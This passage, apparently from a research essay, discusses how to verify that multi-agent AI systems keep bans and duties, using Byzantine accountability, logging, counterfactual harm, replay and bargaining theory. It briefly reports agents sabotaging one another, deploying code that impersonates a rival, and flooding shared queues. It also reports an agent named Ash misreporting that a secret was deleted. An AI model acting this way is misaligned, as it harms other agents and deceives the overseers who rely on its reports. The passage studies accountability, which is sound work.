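| Commission, with or without agreement | f + 2 | 7 |
| Omission, without agreement | 3f + 4 | 19 |
| Omission, with agreement | (N − 1)² | 81 |

The first two results require f + 2 < N. The third is unavoidable only if (N − 1)/2 < f < N − 2, which means correct nodes may lack a majority. The example, with N = 10 and f = 5, meets both conditions. When correct nodes are guaranteed a majority, they can follow the majority view of a group of 2f + 1 nodes, with an overhead of roughly N(2f + 1). For ten nodes with at most one faulty, that is about 30.

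The number of messages probably wouldn't stop anyone from imposing duties on ten AI agents, because sending short messages takes little compute compared with running the models. It matters more that 81 messages establish only a shared suspicion of a missing act, which may be wrong, while seven are enough to prove a forbidden one.

### Why a permanent verdict needs a message

Civit, Gilbert and colleagues prove in *Crime and Punishment in Distributed Byzantine Decision Tasks* that if message delays have no known limit, no system can permanently convict a node for silence alone without risking a mistake. If one node permanently convicts another without having detected a commission fault, we can construct a second run in which the accused is correct. In that run, the accused sends every message it sent in the first, plus the required ones that were missing, but the network delays the additional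 messages until after the conviction. The accuser sees the same thing in both runs, so in the second it convicts a correct node. Every permanent conviction must therefore rest on a commission fault.

On this basis, Civit and colleagues criticise PeerReview for leaving some misbehaving nodes under permanent suspicion. They also find that if a protocol can tolerate t faulty nodes, and correct nodes still reach outputs that the task does not allow together, at least t + 1 nodes must have committed commission faults. After the most serious failures of such protocols, the other nodes could therefore always prove that particular nodes were at fault.

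Commission faults are either equivocation or evasion, and equivocation is much easier to prove. A node equivocates when it sends two messages that no correct node would send in the same run, as B did when it kept separate logs for A and C. The two signed messages are enough to prove the fault. A node commits an evasion fault when it sends a message before receiving another message that it needed first. The message it sends may look entirely proper, because the fault is that the sender had not received the other one.

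Many practical bans have exceptions, so proving a breach can require proving that something did not happen, as it does with a duty. If the rule is "do not lock another agent's account without the operator's approval" and the log shows that A locked B's account, A broke the rule only if no approval came. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a similar invented case, in which a firm's agent may send attachments outside the firm only with a person's prior approval. The mail gateway shows that one email went out, and the authorisation server has no approval for it. That proves a breach only if the server's log is complete. For another email, the firm has lost the server's log for the relevant hour, so Zhao's verdict is "undecidable".

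Civit and colleagues describe a remedy in which the sender of a message must attach the signed message that justifies it. On the shared server, every command to lock an account would have to carry the operator's signed approval. A command without that approval would then be enough to show a violation. But the attached messages may need justifications of their own, so the chain of attachments can grow long.

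### What deadlines change

If everyone knows the longest time that a message and its reply can take, a missing reply is stronger evidence of a fault. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov note that nodes can then establish an omission fault in finite time and suspect the culprit forever. The waiting node knows that no reply came, but it must still convince outsiders, who have only its word for it.

*Accountable Liveness* (Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2025) establishes the limits of what evidence about silence can prove. It studies protocols in which nodes agree on an ordered list of transactions, such as those behind blockchains, and gives each transaction a deadline. When the protocol stalls, each node signs a statement naming the nodes it blames. Honest nodes never blame one another while the network is working properly. So if most nodes are honest and the network works most of the time, a node that the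 majority blames in most periods must be guilty.

This basic test can miss culprits, so Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden refine it to always find some after a long enough stall. They prove that this guarantee is possible only if the network is unreliable less than half the time and fewer than half the nodes are dishonest. In contrast, suitable protocols can prove who sent conflicting messages even if all but two nodes are dishonest, without any extra assumption about timing. Deadlines therefore make duties easier to verify, but duties remain harder to verify than bans because proving silence requires a majority of nodes to report honestly.

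That condition is hard for a small group of agents to meet. Among three agents, at most one can be dishonest, but in Anthropic's experiment with the conflicting migrations, all three often committed sabotage.

An agent may also be silent towards only some of the others. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Vigil*, note that if B complains that A sent it nothing, an outsider can't tell whether A withheld the message or B is pretending not to have received it. They prove that when up to f nodes may be faulty, a faulty node can ignore up to f honest ones and still look honest to the rest. In one of their examples, with 31 nodes, each dishonest node can ignore up to 10 honest ones, and the system accuses it if it ignores an eleventh. An agent that shares data with everyone except its main rival would stay well below that threshold.

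Lowering the threshold would convict more honest nodes. When the network lost 2% of messages, a rule that convicted a node after f + 1 accusations falsely convicted 91.2% of honest nodes. Requiring accusations from a majority reduced this to 0.002%. These limits assume that nobody can observe the link between two other nodes, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they would not apply to a trusted monitor. The operator of a shared server may be able to act as that monitor by requiring agents to exchange files through a service it runs. The operator would then know whether A sent the file before the deadline.

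### From nodes to AI agents

PeerReview's replay assumes that a correct node is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same outputs. Language-model agents' outputs vary from run to run, so a different offer from a second copy of the model wouldn't prove that the first copy broke a rule.

Part of the method survives. PeerReview separates the software that it checks from an application that it leaves alone, such as a user interface. An operator could put the language model on the unchecked side, treat its choices as inputs, and replay only the fixed program that handles its messages. That program might refuse to lend more than 10 units, and a replay could show whether an agent had bypassed it. For a listed ban the operator doesn't even need replay. Haeberlen and colleagues describe an earlier storage system, CATS, that found faults by checking logs against written rules. The loss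 of determinism therefore does most damage to duties that call for judgement, where the only reference for correct conduct would be another run of the model. (Replay with one agent's conduct changed has a different use, in estimating harm.)

PeerReview also requires at least one correct node among each node and its witnesses. Agents competing for the same codebase are poor witnesses, so the operator should supply one of its own. PeerReview detects only faults that affect messages between nodes, and an agent can kill a process through the operating system without any message recording it. If A kills B's process this way, B stops answering and its witnesses begin to suspect it. The system would then hold B responsible for neglecting a duty, even though A broke the ban.

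PeerReview assumes that a faulty node can't forge a correct node's signature, but an agent with root access might be able to copy a rival's key and sign a forbidden command in its name. Some of Anthropic's agents deployed malicious code that appeared to belong to another agent. Signed proof of a forbidden act is only as reliable as the protection of the keys, which should be stored where no agent can reach them.

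Agents' own reports are weak evidence that they have performed a duty. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents email accounts, file storage and command-line access, and let twenty researchers try to break them over two weeks. One researcher asked an agent called Ash to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it reset its local email set-up and reported that the secret was gone, but its owner could still see the email on the provider's website.

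Ash had done something drastic, and its report may have been an honest mistake. A signature on the report would have proved only that Ash made it. The evidence has to come from whoever holds what the duty concerns, in this case the email provider. Shapira and colleagues also let their agents edit their own memory and instruction files, so an agent's later account of its actions or instructions might not match the original.

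### Identifiers and logs for agents

An exposed node must not be able to return under a new name, so Haeberlen and colleagues require strong identities. But an AI agent may be able to start copies of itself or hand work to sub-agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes identifiers for individual running agents, which could link a sub-agent's activity to the agent that created it. It also proposes identity binding, which ties an agent to a person or company that can answer for it, without necessarily making that identity public. Existing tools do only part of this. An access token identifies an agent to one service but doesn't connect its conduct across several, and many users may share an internet address. Chan and colleagues warn that agent identifiers could be stolen too.

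Standards are still at an early stage. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft from the IETF, which sets many internet standards, proposed building on existing methods for identifying software and granting it access. A working group has adopted the draft and replaced it with one called AIMS. According to Zhao, the September 2026 version of AIMS requires tamper-evident audit records, but its seven minimum fields include the requested action and not details such as an email's recipient. That omission would matter for a ban on locking other agents' accounts, because a record that reads "lock account" without naming the account wouldn't show whether an agent had attacked a rival or secured its own account.

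The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for certain products. Zhao points out that the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever runs the software that coordinates several agents responsible for keeping records coherent across them. That seems sensible for a shared server, because the operator usually has fewer conflicting interests than the agents do.

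Such logs appear to be practical. *Auditable Agents* (2026) reports that checking each action before it runs and producing a signed, hash-chained record adds less than ten milliseconds. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes preserving whole causal chains, including what an agent retrieved, which policy the software checked and which person it consulted, because harm often comes from a sequence of actions. It also proposes anchoring the records on a blockchain to make later changes easier to detect.

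None of this helps if the original record is false or incomplete. *Hearsay* (2026) audited sixteen frameworks for running agents and found that in all of them only the harness, the software that drives the agent, wrote the record. Readers of such records could name what had gone wrong in up to nine runs out of ten, but even the best of them noticed only half of the researchers' alterations. Zhao reports from the same work that a hash chain over the harness's own log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. PeerReview's hash chains work better because a second party holds its own signed copy of every message, while an agent's private log has no such copy to check against.

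Independent records matter most for showing that an agent obeyed a ban. Zhao proves that if an agent could have broken a rule without changing any independent record, no sound method can confirm that it complied. Confirming that an agent never locked a rival's account therefore requires a record, written by someone else, that would have captured every lockout.

### Obeying the letter of the rule

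Even a perfect version of PeerReview would check only whether nodes follow the protocol as written. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a cooperative storage system in which users declare how much space they will contribute. If the protocol accepts a declaration of zero, a user can store files on everyone else's machines and contribute nothing. This defeats the purpose of the system, but PeerReview can't expose the user because the user has broken no rule.

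They suggest requiring a minimum contribution, so that the system can expose anyone who refuses to store that much. This would also work for some duties among AI agents, such as answering a certain number of requests or sharing a particular dataset. But it encourages agents to contribute exactly the minimum, and it works only when contributions can be counted. A minimum would not have caught the Rust agent's attempt to choose favourable measures for the bake-off, because that agent took part fully.

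## Measuring harm and benefit against what would have happened otherwise

A minimum contribution to a storage system is easy to check, because anyone can count what an agent has stored. But many rules that operators would like to impose on an agent depend on how another agent, B, fares. Both the ban "do not leave B worse off" and the duty "help B as much as you should" compare B's actual result with a baseline, the result B would have had if the first agent had acted differently. Even a complete log doesn't contain this baseline, because it records only what happened.

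### Four baselines for one afternoon

Suppose A and B share a server on which agents reserve memory before they use it. B has 100 jobs to run in an afternoon and finishes 60. A reserves a large block of memory at noon, works until three o'clock and then releases it. A had also promised to share its test results, which would have saved B some work, but never did. The table gives invented figures for how many jobs B would have finished if A had acted differently.

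| Baseline | Jobs B would have finished | B's actual 60 jobs by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A is absent, so B can use all the memory | 70 | 10 worse |
| A is idle, reserving the memory and then doing nothing | 50 | 10 better |
| A does what is customary, releasing the memory when it finishes | 60 | No difference |
| A does what it agreed, and also shares its test results | 80 | 20 worse |

A broke the ban if the baseline is A's absence or the agreement, and kept it if the baseline is idleness or custom. Verifying the duty to cooperate requires the same figures. A helped B by ten jobs compared with idling, and whether that was enough depends on whether custom or the promise sets the standard. Measured against the promise, "A harmed B" and "A failed to help B" describe the same 20 missing jobs.

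Each baseline has its own weakness. An agent can exploit the idle baseline by reserving far more memory than it needs, since releasing any of it then counts as help. Custom changes with conduct, so if most agents flood a queue with requests, flooding becomes customary and stops counting as harm. The absent baseline requires a guess about who would have used the free memory. A written agreement probably leaves least to argue about, but agents that have never been in contact don't have one, and a checker must still estimate how many jobs the promised test results would have saved. (Bargaining theory has a baseline of its own, the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if talks fail.)

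### Two definitions of harm

The most widely accepted philosophical account defines harm by comparison: an act harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this account into a formula. They choose a default action, such as doing nothing, giving a placebo or following standard clinical practice, and work out how much better off the person would have been under it:

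harm = Σ P(y\* under the default | what actually happened) × max(0, U(y\*) − U(y))

Here y is the actual outcome, y\* is an outcome the default might have produced, and U is the value of an outcome to the person affected. The sum runs over all possible y\*, and the "max" keeps only those that would have been better than y. Benefit is defined the same way, except that it keeps only those that would have been worse. Richens and colleagues prove that an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals the average difference it makes to U, compared with the default.

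An average can therefore hide harm. In their example, half of all patients with a disease die if untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both lead to 80% survival. The first harms no one, but the second kills some patients who would have lived without it, and they make up 10% of all patients. Similarly, if A runs a clean-up script on a server that rescues 40 of B's runs and ruins 10, the average effect is the same as if it had rescued 30 and ruined none.

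Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of well-being in place of a default action. On their definition, A's conduct harms B if two conditions hold:

1. B's outcome is worth less to B than the default level.
2. A's conduct, as opposed to some alternative, caused this outcome as opposed to a better one.

In the technical sense used here, A "caused" B's outcome, roughly, if the outcome changes when a checker changes A's conduct in a model of the events. The checker may hold other events fixed as they actually happened.

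This permission matters when one cause pre-empts another. Suppose A kills B's build at noon, and C's script, set to kill the same build a second later, has nothing left to kill. C's script would have killed the build if A hadn't, so a plain comparison shows no harm. Beckers and colleagues would hold fixed the fact that C's script killed nothing. The build then survives if A leaves it alone, so A harmed B. (Their own example is Batman dying of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits him.) The main definition in Richens and colleagues is the plain comparison, so under it A did no harm. They also offer a broader definition that follows only selected causal paths and can give the same answer as Beckers and colleagues, who object that it gives no principle for selecting the paths.

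Failure to help raises a different difficulty. Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so on the plain comparison Batman harmed him, which seems wrong. Both papers avoid this result by choosing a suitable default. Beckers and colleagues set it at Robin having no clubs, but they would raise it if Robin were Batman's caddy and had received new clubs every season. They also hold that a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one. The two cases differ only in the default. A platform can therefore turn any duty to help into a ban on harm by raising the default, so the distinction between bans and duties matters little at this level.

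The two kinds of default lead to different verdicts when an agent takes the standard action and the result is bad. Suppose a doctor prescribes the recommended drug and the patient has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If the default action is to prescribe the recommended drug, the formula in Richens and colleagues gives zero harm. Beckers and colleagues consider this a mistake, since the doctor clearly harmed the patient, though by accident. A default action is still useful for enforcement, because it gives agents a safe course to follow and a checker doesn't need to estimate anything to clear an agent that followed it. A default level seems better suited to deciding who deserves compensation.

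A checker also has to decide which alternatives were open to the agent. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car steers into a fence to avoid a worse crash. Its manufacturer considers two options, the fence or the crash, and concludes that the car prevented something worse. The injured driver adds a third option, that the car could have alerted him in time, and concludes that it caused him what the paper calls strict harm. An agent that throttles a rival "to keep the server from crashing" could make the manufacturer's argument, and the rival could reply that the agent should have asked first.

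Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, object to comparing options this way. In their example of three tuberculosis treatments, the second is less harmful than the first and the third is less harmful than the second, yet the third is more harmful than the first. They prefer to rank options by expected utility, which can't produce such a cycle. But the treatment that never kills and the one that kills 10% of patients who would have lived have the same expected utility, and a ban on harm is presumably meant to distinguish them. Measuring every option against one fixed default would also avoid the cycle, because each option would have a single harm score.

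### What averages can and can't prove

Even with an agreed baseline, a checker usually has only statistics. Suppose B succeeds in 80% of runs without some conduct by A and in 60% of runs with it. These rates alone don't show that the conduct ruined exactly 20% of runs. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) derives how much can be concluded from such rates.

Every run belongs to one of four groups. B may succeed whatever A does, fail whatever A does, fail only with A's conduct, or fail only without it. Call the shares of the last three groups b, h and g. With the conduct, the failures are the runs in b and h:

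b + h = 0.4

Without the conduct, they are the runs in b and g:

b + g = 0.2

Subtracting gives h = 0.2 + g. Since g can't be negative, h is at least 0.2. Since b can't be negative either, h is at most 0.4. The conduct therefore turned success into failure in between 20% and 40% of runs. In general, if f₁ is the failure rate with the conduct and f₀ the rate without it,

max(0, f₁ − f₀) ≤ h ≤ min(f₁, 1 − f₀)

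The checker can't narrow this range with more data of the same kind, because both ends of the range fit the averages exactly. The next table shows this for 100 runs.

| Group of runs | Lowest harm | Highest harm |
|---|---|---|
| B succeeds either way | 60 | 40 |
| B fails either way | 20 | 0 |
| B fails only with A's conduct | 20 | 40 |
| B fails only without A's conduct | 0 | 20 |

In the case with the highest harm, A's conduct also rescues 20 runs. This can happen on a real server, for instance if A's heavy traffic causes the system to add machines that B can also use.

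B fails in 40 of the 100 runs with the conduct, and A caused between 20 and 40 of those failures. The probability that A's conduct caused a given failure, which Tian and Pearl call the probability of necessity, is therefore between one half and one. If the operator knows that the conduct can never help B, g is zero and the probability is exactly one half. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required a doubled risk before holding a defendant responsible. More than doubling the risk guarantees a probability above one half. Here the risk exactly doubles, from 20% to 40%, so the figures don't establish that A more likely than not caused a given failure. They also don't rule out that A caused all 40.

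These bounds assume that A's conduct was unrelated to how hard B's run was going to be. But agents choose when to act, and A may interfere mostly when the server is already overloaded. Tian and Pearl show that combining an experiment with records of free choices can then reveal more than either alone. In their invented lawsuit, 16 of 1,000 patients died in an experiment when given a drug, and 14 of 1,000 died without it. Among patients who chose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users died. The experiment alone might suggest a one in eight chance that the drug caused a user's death. But it also implies that 28 of the 2,000 patients who chose for themselves would have died if none had taken the drug. The 28 non-users who died account for all of those deaths, so both users who died would have survived without the drug.

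The numbers are contrived, but the method could work on servers, where operators have logs of agents' free choices and can run experiments. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows how partial knowledge of the causal structure can tighten such bounds further.

### Running the afternoon again

An operator can sometimes restore a software run to an earlier moment and repeat it with one agent's conduct changed. This comes much closer to a direct comparison than is possible in medicine, where nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses this method to test whether language models can diagnose a failed run by another agent. The method has five steps when adapted to a case where agent A is suspected of locking out agent B.

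1. Choose what A does in place of the lockout. This choice sets the baseline, so replay can't make it for the checker.
2. Restore the system to the moment before the lockout. Canale and Soulis re-execute every recorded action and check that each result matches the original byte for byte.
3. Substitute the replacement action and let the agents continue on their own, five times in their set-up.
4. Repeat the process with A's original action. Canale and Soulis call this control a placebo, because it shows how often the run would have recovered after a restart anyway.
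5. Subtract the success rate under the original action from the rate under the replacement.

If B always succeeds without the lockout and always fails with it, the Tian–Pearl range narrows to a single value and A's conduct explains the whole failure. If B succeeds in 80% of the repeats without it and 60% with it, the range is still 20% to 40%. The remaining uncertainty is about what happened after the lockout, because replay holds everything before it fixed. A real verdict would also need more than five repeats.

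Canale and Soulis tried the method on 62 failures in a simulated retailer's back office, where the agents had made honest mistakes. The best of 13 models proposed single replacement actions that raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, but five of the failures weren't repaired by any of the 13. The score rewards any replacement that works, even if the original action wasn't the earliest cause. A third agent that could have rescued B with one command would therefore also look decisive to a checker, whether or not it had any duty to help.

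The most obvious limit is random sampling, which *RippleCP* (2026) had no way to control when comparing matched runs of coding agents. The difference between two runs could even change sign from one pair to the next, so the method repeats unstable comparisons. But *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) points out that averaging repeated runs can't generally remove a systematic error in how a replay behaves.

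Such errors can be hard to notice. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. They restored each state several times and continued it with a fixed program, so no language model added randomness. The restored copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position in the stream of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. Once the researchers saved and restored that position, all 24 states matched the original run. The differences never changed the final score in this test, but a checker can't count on that and should compare a replay with the original run as well as with other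 replays.

Other parts of the world are harder to save. *RippleCP* restored its checkpoints in about ten seconds on average, but they held files and what the agent could see, not the running processes. That would be a serious gap in a dispute over which agent killed another's process. No snapshot of the server can reverse an email that has already been sent or reset a price on an outside market.

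Other agents also adapt. If A doesn't lock B out, B may use the time to lock out A, or C may attack B first. A replay that lets everyone react measures the total effect of A's conduct, while one that holds the others' actions fixed measures something closer to its direct effect. These effects could easily differ among agents that sabotage one another, as in Anthropic's migration experiment. If the replay lets C react, the checker would clear A whenever C would have done the same damage, which is the problem of pre-emption again. Under Beckers and colleagues' approach, the checker would block C's attack in the replay because it never took place in the original run.

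Two agents may also cause a harm together. Suppose A and C each take half of the server's memory, and B fails only when both do. Removing either A or C would have prevented the failure, so each appears responsible for the whole loss. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) divides the effect between interacting steps with Shapley values, which average each contributor's effect over every order in which the contributors could be added. This assigns half of the loss to A and half to C. An equal split may seem unfair if A knew what C had already taken. The system has also passed tests only on synthetic examples.

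Finally, the checker needs access to the same models. Agents on a shared server may belong to different companies, which can update or withdraw a model between the incident and the inquiry. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn that exact replay may be impossible for company-hosted models, in which case the checker can compare only the distributions of many runs. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) adds that restarting from a frozen state doesn't prove causation by itself, and that the study must still state its controls, repeats and possible confounders.

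### Finding the agent and the step

When a failed run can't be replayed, someone has to judge from the log which agent caused the failure. Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, tests how well language models do this. It contains 184 failed runs by groups of agents, and people have labelled each with the responsible agent and the decisive step. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the decisive step is the earliest one whose correction would have turned failure into success. The label is therefore a counterfactual judgment, which the annotators made without rerunning anything.

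The best of the original methods identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2%, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). *DeFA* (2026), which traces how each step used the results of earlier ones, has since reached 72.3% for the agent and 52.7% for the step. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does slightly better on steps in the part of the benchmark with automatically generated groups of agents. Hand-designed groups remain harder.

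| Test | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best original method | | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, all runs | *DeFA* | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When, generated groups | *Adaptive Influence Graphs* | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Who&When, hand-designed groups | Jin and colleagues | not given | 33.3% |
| Who&When, runs of 33 to 130 steps | *DeFA* | not given | 17.2% |

The scores are much higher on *Who&When Pro*, a successor to Who&When with 12,326 failures. Each failure exactly replays the start of a successful run and then injects a single error, so the step where it began is known. *DeFA* found the right step in 80.3% of a sample of these runs, and Jin and colleagues reached 91.4% after training on other runs from the same benchmark. Real disputes are more like the long runs in the original test. In LongRCA, a benchmark of long runs discussed in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM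 Agents*, the root cause lies a median of 48 steps before the end, and the strongest method found it 13.2% of the time. An operator could use these tools to decide where to start an investigation, but punishing whichever agent *DeFA* named on Who&When would mean punishing the wrong one more than a quarter of the time.

Some of the apparent skill may also come from how people label failures. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step, without reading the run, is right 67% to 96% of the time on the data they examined. They used replay to look for a step that had made success impossible, and found one in only 66 of 596 failures. In most of the others, the agent stopped while it could still have finished the task. No step caused these failures, so the researchers had to mark, by convention,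 the point where the agent gave up.

A harmful act happens at a definite moment, which a checker can restore and change. Neglect of a duty to help is harder to test, because the agent could have helped at many moments and the checker has to decide which one to change and what help to insert. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds that even ordinary failures by groups of agents often have several plausible explanations and no single root cause. A deadline removes part of the difficulty for duties, because it fixes when the agent should have acted.

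### Bans on effects and bans on acts

A checker enforcing a ban on leaving other agents worse off must make every judgment in this section. The checker must pick a baseline, decide whether a pre-empted harm counts, estimate what B would have achieved, and separate A's contribution from everyone else's. Checking whether A helped B enough takes the same work, so wording the rule as a ban does not reduce the checker's work.

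Checking a ban on locking another agent's account doesn't require estimating what would have happened otherwise. If A locked B's account, A broke the rule, even if C would have locked it a second later or B had already finished its work. A duty to release reserved memory by three o'clock is just as simple to check. But such rules count some harmless acts as violations and miss harms they don't list. The agents that flooded Anthropic's job queue, for instance, would have complied with a ban on locking accounts.

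An operator can reduce that drawback by measuring effects when writing the list, and afterwards checking only acts. If experiments show that heavy flooding lowers other agents' success rate from 80% to 60%, the operator can cap requests at five a second without knowing which failures the flooding caused. The average effect is enough to justify a general rule, though not to prove that an agent caused a particular failure. A checker then only has to count requests.

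## Judging whether a bargain was fair or an agent cooperated

A cap on requests is easy to check because it specifies an act and a number, which a duty to bargain fairly does not. To judge whether a deal was fair, a checker has to know how much each side values what they divided, what each would have got without a deal (the disagreement point), and which standard of fairness applies. The negotiation log usually contains none of this information.

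### One deal and three standards

Suppose agents A and B have to divide 100 hours of computing time. A values every hour equally. B has a smaller job and values only its first 40 hours. If they can't agree, neither gets any.

John Nash's 1950 bargaining solution is the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. If B gets x hours, and x is at most 40, the product is x(100 − x), which increases with x. Hours beyond 40 reduce A's gain without increasing B's, so the product falls. B therefore gets 40 hours and A gets 60.

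The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, from 1975, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. A could gain at most 100 hours and B at most 40, so

x/40 = (100 − x)/100

which gives B about 28.6 hours. Each side ends up with roughly 71% of its maximum. An equal split is simpler and gives B 50 hours, ten of which it can't use.

Now suppose the agents agree on 65 hours for A and 35 for B.

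| Standard | Hours for A | Hours for B | B's 35 hours by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 60 | 40 | 5 too few |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 71.4 | 28.6 | 6.4 too many |
| Equal split | 50 | 50 | 15 too few |

A took too much by two of the standards and too little by the third. If the platform only told the agents to "bargain fairly", the 65/35 deal can't count as a proven breach. If it had adopted Nash's solution in advance, the deal would be a breach, unless the platform also allowed a margin of five hours.

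If B had valued all 100 hours, both bargaining solutions would have given it 50. When B's job shrinks, Nash's solution takes away only the hours B can't use, while Kalai–Smorodinsky cuts B's share further because B now has less to gain. Whether an agent with less to gain should get less is a moral question. If a useful hour is worth the same to both agents, adding up the value doesn't answer it, because every division that gives B 40 hours or fewer has the same total.

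B also has a reason to lie. If B claims to value every hour, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it 50 hours instead of 28.6. An equal split doesn't depend on the agents' values, so anyone can verify it from the log, but it wastes ten hours that A could have used.

The disagreement point matters just as much. If A could get 50 hours from another provider when talks fail, Nash's solution gives B only 25 hours, and the 65/35 deal looks generous. Agents can also change the disagreement point. Suppose A has no fallback but B could get 20 hours elsewhere. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution then gives B 36 hours. If A locks B out of its other account before the talks begin, B's share drops back to 28.6, and a checker who accepts the current disagreement point will approve a deal that A improved for itself by sabotage. So a platform can't really enforce fair bargaining unless it also enforces a ban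 on disabling other agents.

The same gap in the evidence appears when agents haggle over a price. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, ran 15,000 negotiations among five language models. Each agent had a private limit: the most the buyer would pay, b, or the least the seller would accept, s. At a price p, the buyer's share of the gains is

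(b − p)/(b − s)

Suppose the price is $60 and the buyer would have paid $100. If the lowest price the seller would have accepted was $20, they shared the gains equally. If the seller's lowest price was $50, the buyer took 80% of the gains. The offers could be identical in both cases. Bergemann and colleagues made agents submit offers and acceptances through separate tools from their chat messages, so the logs show exactly who offered what. But the researchers could calculate each agent's share only because they had set the agents' price limits themselves.

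### Why a failed negotiation proves little

A missed deal that would have benefited both agents doesn't prove that either bargained badly. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that when each side's value is private and either could turn out higher, any trading rules will miss some beneficial trades if they make honesty each side's best policy, leave neither side expecting to lose by taking part, and need no subsidy.

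The size of the problem is easy to work out when the buyer's value b and the seller's value s are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, restate the budget condition that any workable rule must meet. Write x(s, b) for the probability that the two sides trade, F for each side's cumulative distribution and f for its density. Averaged over all pairs of values,

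[b − (1 − F_B(b))/f_B(b) − s − F_S(s)/f_S(s)] · x(s, b)

must not be negative. With uniform values, the bracket becomes 2(b − s) − 1. The condition then means that the gap b − s, averaged over the trades that take place, must be at least one half.

If every beneficial trade took place, the average gap would be only one third. The rule therefore has to block some trades. It should block those with the smallest gaps, because they are worth least and pull the average down most. If trade occurs only when the gap is at least c, the average gap is c + (1 − c)/3. Setting this equal to one half gives c = 1/4.

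The buyer's value exceeds the seller's in half of all pairs, and exceeds it by at least one quarter in (3/4)²/2 = 9/32 of them. Even the best rule therefore completes only 9/16 of the beneficial trades. The 43.75% it loses are the trades that yield the smallest gains, so they account for only about 16% of the possible gains.

Myerson and Satterthwaite also showed that a simple game studied by Chatterjee and Samuelson does as well as any rule can in this case. Both sides submit sealed offers, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. In the relevant equilibrium, a buyer with value b offers 2b/3 + 1/12, and a seller with value s asks 2s/3 + 1/4. A buyer with a value of 0.6 offers about 0.48, and a seller with a value of 0.4 asks about 0.52, so they don't trade, although both would have gained at a price of 0.5. Each did the best it could given how the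 other was bidding. A checker that sees only the failure can't distinguish this pair from one in which an agent stalled on purpose.

Other distributions can be worse. Liu and colleagues proved that the best rule always keeps at least half of the possible gains, and that in some cases it can't keep more. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that the theorem depends on how the traders value money, and that fully efficient trade is possible if the traders are risk-averse enough.

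Language-model agents fail much less often than the uniform example might suggest. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, the models closed between 86% and 98% of the deals that could benefit both sides, depending on the model and its role. This makes a failure somewhat more suspicious, but only if the checker knows that a deal was possible. In 200 of the 600 listings, no price could have satisfied both agents. If a pair closed 95% of the 400 possible deals and none of the impossible ones, it would fail 220 times, and 200 of those failures would be correct. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) recounts earlier findings that some agents failed to agree even though their interests overlapped. Even then, success depends on both agents' strategies, so the failure doesn't show which one was at fault.

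An operator may have an advantage over a labour tribunal or a court, because users often write an agent's limits into its instructions. An operator who could read both agents' instructions would know whether a deal was possible. But users would soon learn that their agents' duties depended on those limits, and the incentive to lie about them would shift from the agents to the users.

### Uneven deals without misconduct

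Liang and Xu (2026) found in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* that very uneven deals don't reliably point to unfair conduct. They ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts, using nine models from three companies. When copies of the same model played both sides, with prompts written to a common template, the buyer took an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. The Qwen buyers are unlikely to have gained their larger share by cheating, because the sellers were copies of the same model.

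In Liang and Xu's study, each agent's prompt set its patience by stating how much it would lose from delay. These figures accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the agents divided the gains. A user chooses that setting, so a lopsided deal may reflect the user's choice rather than anything the agent did in the talks. The order of play also matters. In the tournament run by Bergemann and colleagues, sellers posted the first price, and when OpenAI's o3 negotiated with itself, the seller took 67.7% of the gains.

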